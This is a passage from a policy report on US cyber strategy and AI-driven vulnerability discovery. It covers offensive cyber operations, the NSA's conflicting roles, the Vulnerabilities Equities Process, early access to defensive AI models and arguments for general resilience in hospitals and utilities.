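| Modernize and secure federal networks | Better technology, easier purchasing and constant searches for intruders | AI-powered defense of federal networks |
| Secure critical infrastructure | Stronger defenses, quicker recovery and fewer products from adversaries | Not mentioned |
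| Sustain superiority in critical and emerging technologies | Security for AI, cryptocurrencies and quantum computing | AI tools to detect and deceive attackers; agentic AI |
| Build talent and capacity | Training and recruitment | Not mentioned |

The infrastructure pillar names water utilities and hospitals but doesn't mention AI. The main promise on agentic AI is in the technology pillar, where the White House said it would adopt such systems to "securely scale network defense and disruption". "Disruption" presumably means breaking up attackers' operations, so the administration wants agents to do that as well as defend networks. It did not say how much effort would go to each, or whether hospitals would get any of the agents.

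The strategy emphasizes offense throughout. Its opening pages boast of seizing $15 billion from online scammers and of American cyber operators' role in action against Iran and Venezuela. Its first pillar promises the "full suite" of defensive and offensive operations and says the government must defeat attackers before they get into American networks. Washington Technology's *Trump's new cyber strategy details more offensive response to cyber threats* (2026) reports that President Trump's signed introduction describes using America's cyber capabilities for offensive as well as defensive purposes.

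The White House also wants to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) compares this to the long debate over "hack-back", in which a company breaks into its attacker's computers. It lists questions the administration has not answered, including who would approve the targets, what methods companies could use and who would be liable for mistakes. Mistakes are likely because criminals often attack through other people's machines. For example, a security company defending one hospital could disable an attacking server that belongs to another hospital.

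The strategy has no deadlines or budgets. The National Cyber Director had promised an accompanying action plan, but the Congressional Research Service wrote on 11 March that none appeared to have been released. Executive Order 14409 later set deadlines for some of the defensive work.

#### Would more offense tilt the balance?

Disrupting attackers directly could favor defenders. If American operators take down a gang's servers, every hospital the gang is targeting benefits, including those that have patched nothing. An AI agent might also find such servers faster than human analysts can.

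The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran* argues that putting offense first will do little to reduce the threat from countries such as China. It also notes that military action abroad can bring cyberattacks at home, and says the strategy does not address reported break-ins at US critical infrastructure by Iranian state-aligned hackers since the American operation against Iran began. *Trump's Cyber Strategy* (Fattahi, 2026) adds that the turn to offense came amid deep cuts at CISA. The 2027 budget request would cut jobs for field advisers, whom a water company would need if foreign hackers retaliated against it.

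Criminal gangs are easier to hurt than the Chinese state, though AI also helps them rebuild. Offensive operations probably give defenders more time, but the benefit depends on how they use it.

### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence, and it also protects American national security systems. These jobs conflict when it finds a flaw in widely used software. If the NSA tells the software's maker, everyone who installs the patch is safer, including the foreign officials it wants to spy on. If it keeps quiet, it can use the flaw to spy, but so can anyone else who finds it.

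Executive Order 14409 gives the agency a role in both Gold Eagle and the early-access framework. In May, before the order, the administration was still debating whether intelligence agencies should have a bigger part in assessing models (Uren, 2026, *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*).

During the government's 30 days with a covered model, officials could search the hospital's document software for flaws to fix or for flaws to exploit abroad. The order allows conditions on the government's use of a model but does not limit that use to defense. The NSA has reportedly used Mythos, according to The CyberWire.

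There is still good reason to involve the NSA, because its spying reveals what foreign hackers are doing. Schneier's *NSA Using Cyberattack for Defense* describes an NSA operation against Chinese hackers that obtained their source code and new tools. Network defenders could then use this information to improve their automated defenses.

#### Who could see a report early

The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, also sponsors the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs VINCE. The law firm K&L Gates notes that such institutes must be independent and free of conflicts of interest, which is one reason companies trust them with secrets. But they must also fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor, which the firm warns could complicate promises of confidentiality.

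CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows it to tell trusted parties, including sponsors, about a flaw before publication if they can help solve the problem. So the Defense Department could in principle hear about the bank's flaw in the document-preview program before the hospital does. That does not mean anyone passes such reports to the NSA's hackers.

The same policy limits how useful a report would be to a spy. CERT/CC sends each report to the software's maker as soon as practical and normally publishes the flaw 45 days after receiving it, whether or not a patch exists. But Gold Eagle sends only some of its reports to VINCE, and the administration has not published equivalent rules for the rest.

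### How the United States decides whether to keep a flaw

Under the charter the White House published in 2017, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process works roughly like this:

1. An agency that learns of a new, unpublished flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies, and those with an interest in the flaw say whether they want to disclose or keep it.
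3. A board with members from intelligence, defense and civilian agencies weighs the arguments. It considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do with it and how valuable it is for spying.
4. The board tries to agree and votes if it cannot. If it decides to disclose, an agency tells the software's maker. If it decides to keep the flaw, it reconsiders the decision each year.

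Outsiders cannot check most of the decisions. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher, estimated that the NSA held only dozens of secret flaws, while most of the audience at a hacker conference had guessed hundreds or more (Fortune, 2016).

Even one stockpiled flaw can do great damage if it leaks. In 2017 hackers used a leaked NSA tool for attacking Windows in the WannaCry and NotPetya malware, and WannaCry disrupted hospitals across Britain. The law journal article *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) cites both as examples of the risks of stockpiling flaws. Microsoft had published a patch two months before WannaCry, so slow installation was also to blame.

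AI makes keeping a flaw secret riskier. An annual review made more sense when a flaw could stay hidden for years. If open models trail the best closed ones by six or seven months, a gang could find a flaw that only the NSA's model can find today before the board's next review. The process also has to handle more flaws, and the board cannot debate thousands of them as it does dozens.

There is also pressure to use flaws for offense. In *Crash exploit and burn*, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) found that exploiting zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) was becoming harder and more expensive, and argued that the United States must compete with China for a secure supply of offensive capabilities. A clearinghouse that collects newly found flaws would be a tempting source of those capabilities.

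#### Do Gold Eagle reports go through it?

The government has not said. Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the White House's launch announcement mentions the process. The answer may depend on where the flaw came from.

If the bank reports a flaw through VINCE, CERT/CC's policy is to tell the software's maker. A 2020 CISA directive required federal agencies to accept reports of flaws in their own systems and barred them from sending those reports to the equities process, according to HackerOne's *CISA Binding Operational Directive 20-01*. The Congressional Research Service also describes agencies' disclosure policies as separate from that process. The directive does not cover flaws in other people's software that reach Gold Eagle, but it is a useful precedent because Gold Eagle needs researchers' trust as much as the agencies do.

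The equities process is meant for flaws that agencies newly discover themselves, and the order gives the clearinghouse the job of discovering vulnerabilities as well as receiving them. If an official finds a flaw with Mythos, it could reasonably go to the equities board, which might keep it secret. Schlangen's proposal would make secrecy the exception by having the government tell the maker by default.

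### The argument for tilting

OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the "defenders' window" letter of August 2026, is the best-known appeal to give defenders an advantage while they can still get one. According to Otto, its first signatories included Capital One, Mastercard and Visa as well as AI companies. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* reported that the number of signatories soon passed 150.

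The signatories want governments to expand trusted access programs faster and to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments capable defensive AI, authorized testing and hands-on help. This is close to what a policy would need to favor defenders over attackers, because it includes people to help install fixes. The signatories also ask security companies to measure progress by how many organizations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work, while governments have so far mostly published counts of flaws found.

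But only part of the letter argues for favoring defenders over attackers. Much of it concerns ordinary security, such as stronger logins and replacing old systems. The signatories also write that the worldwide spread of cyber capabilities "can be a net positive" because no single company should control the future. A wider spread would help defenders who aren't on any partner list, but it would also help criminals.

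#### When both sides have the same model

A stronger argument for defensive AI holds even if defenders don't get it first. According to The CyberWire, Mozilla argued that attackers benefit when machines can find fewer bugs than people can, because an attacker can spend months looking for one bug. If machines can find nearly all the bugs, the software's maker can remove them cheaply, and the attacker gains less from a long search.

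*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a move from sparse to dense discovery of software flaws. When finding flaws takes scarce experts, attackers and defenders each find a few, rarely the same ones, so fixing one flaw does little to stop an attacker who knows another. As AI searches more thoroughly, defenders find a larger share of the flaws that attackers know about.

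Suppose a gang knows 10 serious flaws in a program, chosen at random from all the flaws in it. If defenders have fixed a share *p* of all the flaws, the chance that they have fixed all 10 is *p*¹⁰, so the chance that the gang can still use at least one is 1 − *p*¹⁰.

| Share of flaws fixed | Chance that at least one of the gang's 10 still works |
|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 65% |
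| 99% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

Fixing half the flaws barely helps, but raising the share fixed from 90% to 99% helps a great deal. This calculation is simplified, since a gang with a similar model would tend to find the same flaws as the defenders, which would help a defender who patches quickly.

But a patch protects the hospital only once it is installed. The organizations in Verizon's study had fully fixed 26% of their critical vulnerabilities. At that rate, the gang would almost certainly get in even if the software's maker had released a patch for every flaw. The essay predicts that AI discovery of flaws will favor defense in the long run, but that 2026 and 2027 will be rough because organizations are slow to roll out patches. It also concludes that exploitation mostly favors attackers, with one defensive exception. This suggests that access programs could be generous with tools that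 find and fix flaws and stricter with those that build exploits.

### The argument for general resilience

The opposing view is that governments should focus less on who gets a model first and more on whether a hospital can survive an attack. AI finds the same flaws for attackers and defenders, so any lead will be brief. Tested backups, two-factor authentication, and network separation between a hospital's document server and its ward systems work regardless of which model the attacker has. They also help when an attacker uses a stolen password, which software patches can't prevent.

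In May the administration was considering mandatory vetting of models before release. The University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* calls that instinct understandable but treats the weak defenses of critical infrastructure as the larger problem. The NCSC found that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the autumn attacks it saw, which supports this view.

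Building resilience also avoids some of the problems with favoring defenders over attackers. A government does not have to choose favored companies, keep its partners secret or make other defenders wait. If it helps 1,000 small hospitals set up proper backups, it can publish the results because criminals would learn little from them.

The weakness of this argument is that governments have given the same advice for many years, and many organizations still have not followed it. They lack the staff and money, and AI could reduce how much of both they need. An AI agent that checks a small hospital's backups every night would improve resilience and also count as AI for defense. It would not favor defenders over attackers by the strict definition, since attackers can use agents too, but the hospital would still benefit.

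Early access to a model helps defenders most in the months after a big jump in AI capability, when old software is full of flaws that nobody could find before. It makes sense to use that period to fix the worst of them in widely used programs. Over several years, an extra engineer at the water company will probably do more good than another month of early access. Current spending does not reflect this well. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic offered selected defenders $100 million in model credits and gave $4 million to open-source security, according to *Policy Pulse*. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched at the time.

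Katie Moussouris of Luta Security suggests that governments consider making commercial software vendors legally liable for flaws, fund open-source maintainers, and require companies to spend a share of their profits from closed software on the open-source code they use. These measures would favor defenders without anyone having to control an AI model, because attackers gain nothing when software ships with fewer flaws. Liability could raise prices or drive small vendors out of the market, so a law would need limits. In the March strategy, the White House promised to "address liability" while reducing the burden of regulation, but it did not say whether software makers would face more liability or less.
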